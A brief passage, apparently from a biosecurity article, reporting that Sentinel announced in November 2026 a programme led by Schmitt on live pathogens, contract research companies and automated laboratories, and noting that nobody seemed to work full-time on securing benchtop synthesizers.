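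Other physical controls are only now getting similar attention. In November 2026, Sentinel announced that Schmitt, who co-wrote its comparison, would start a programme on live pathogens, contract research companies and automated laboratories. As far as Sentinel could tell, nobody was working full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.
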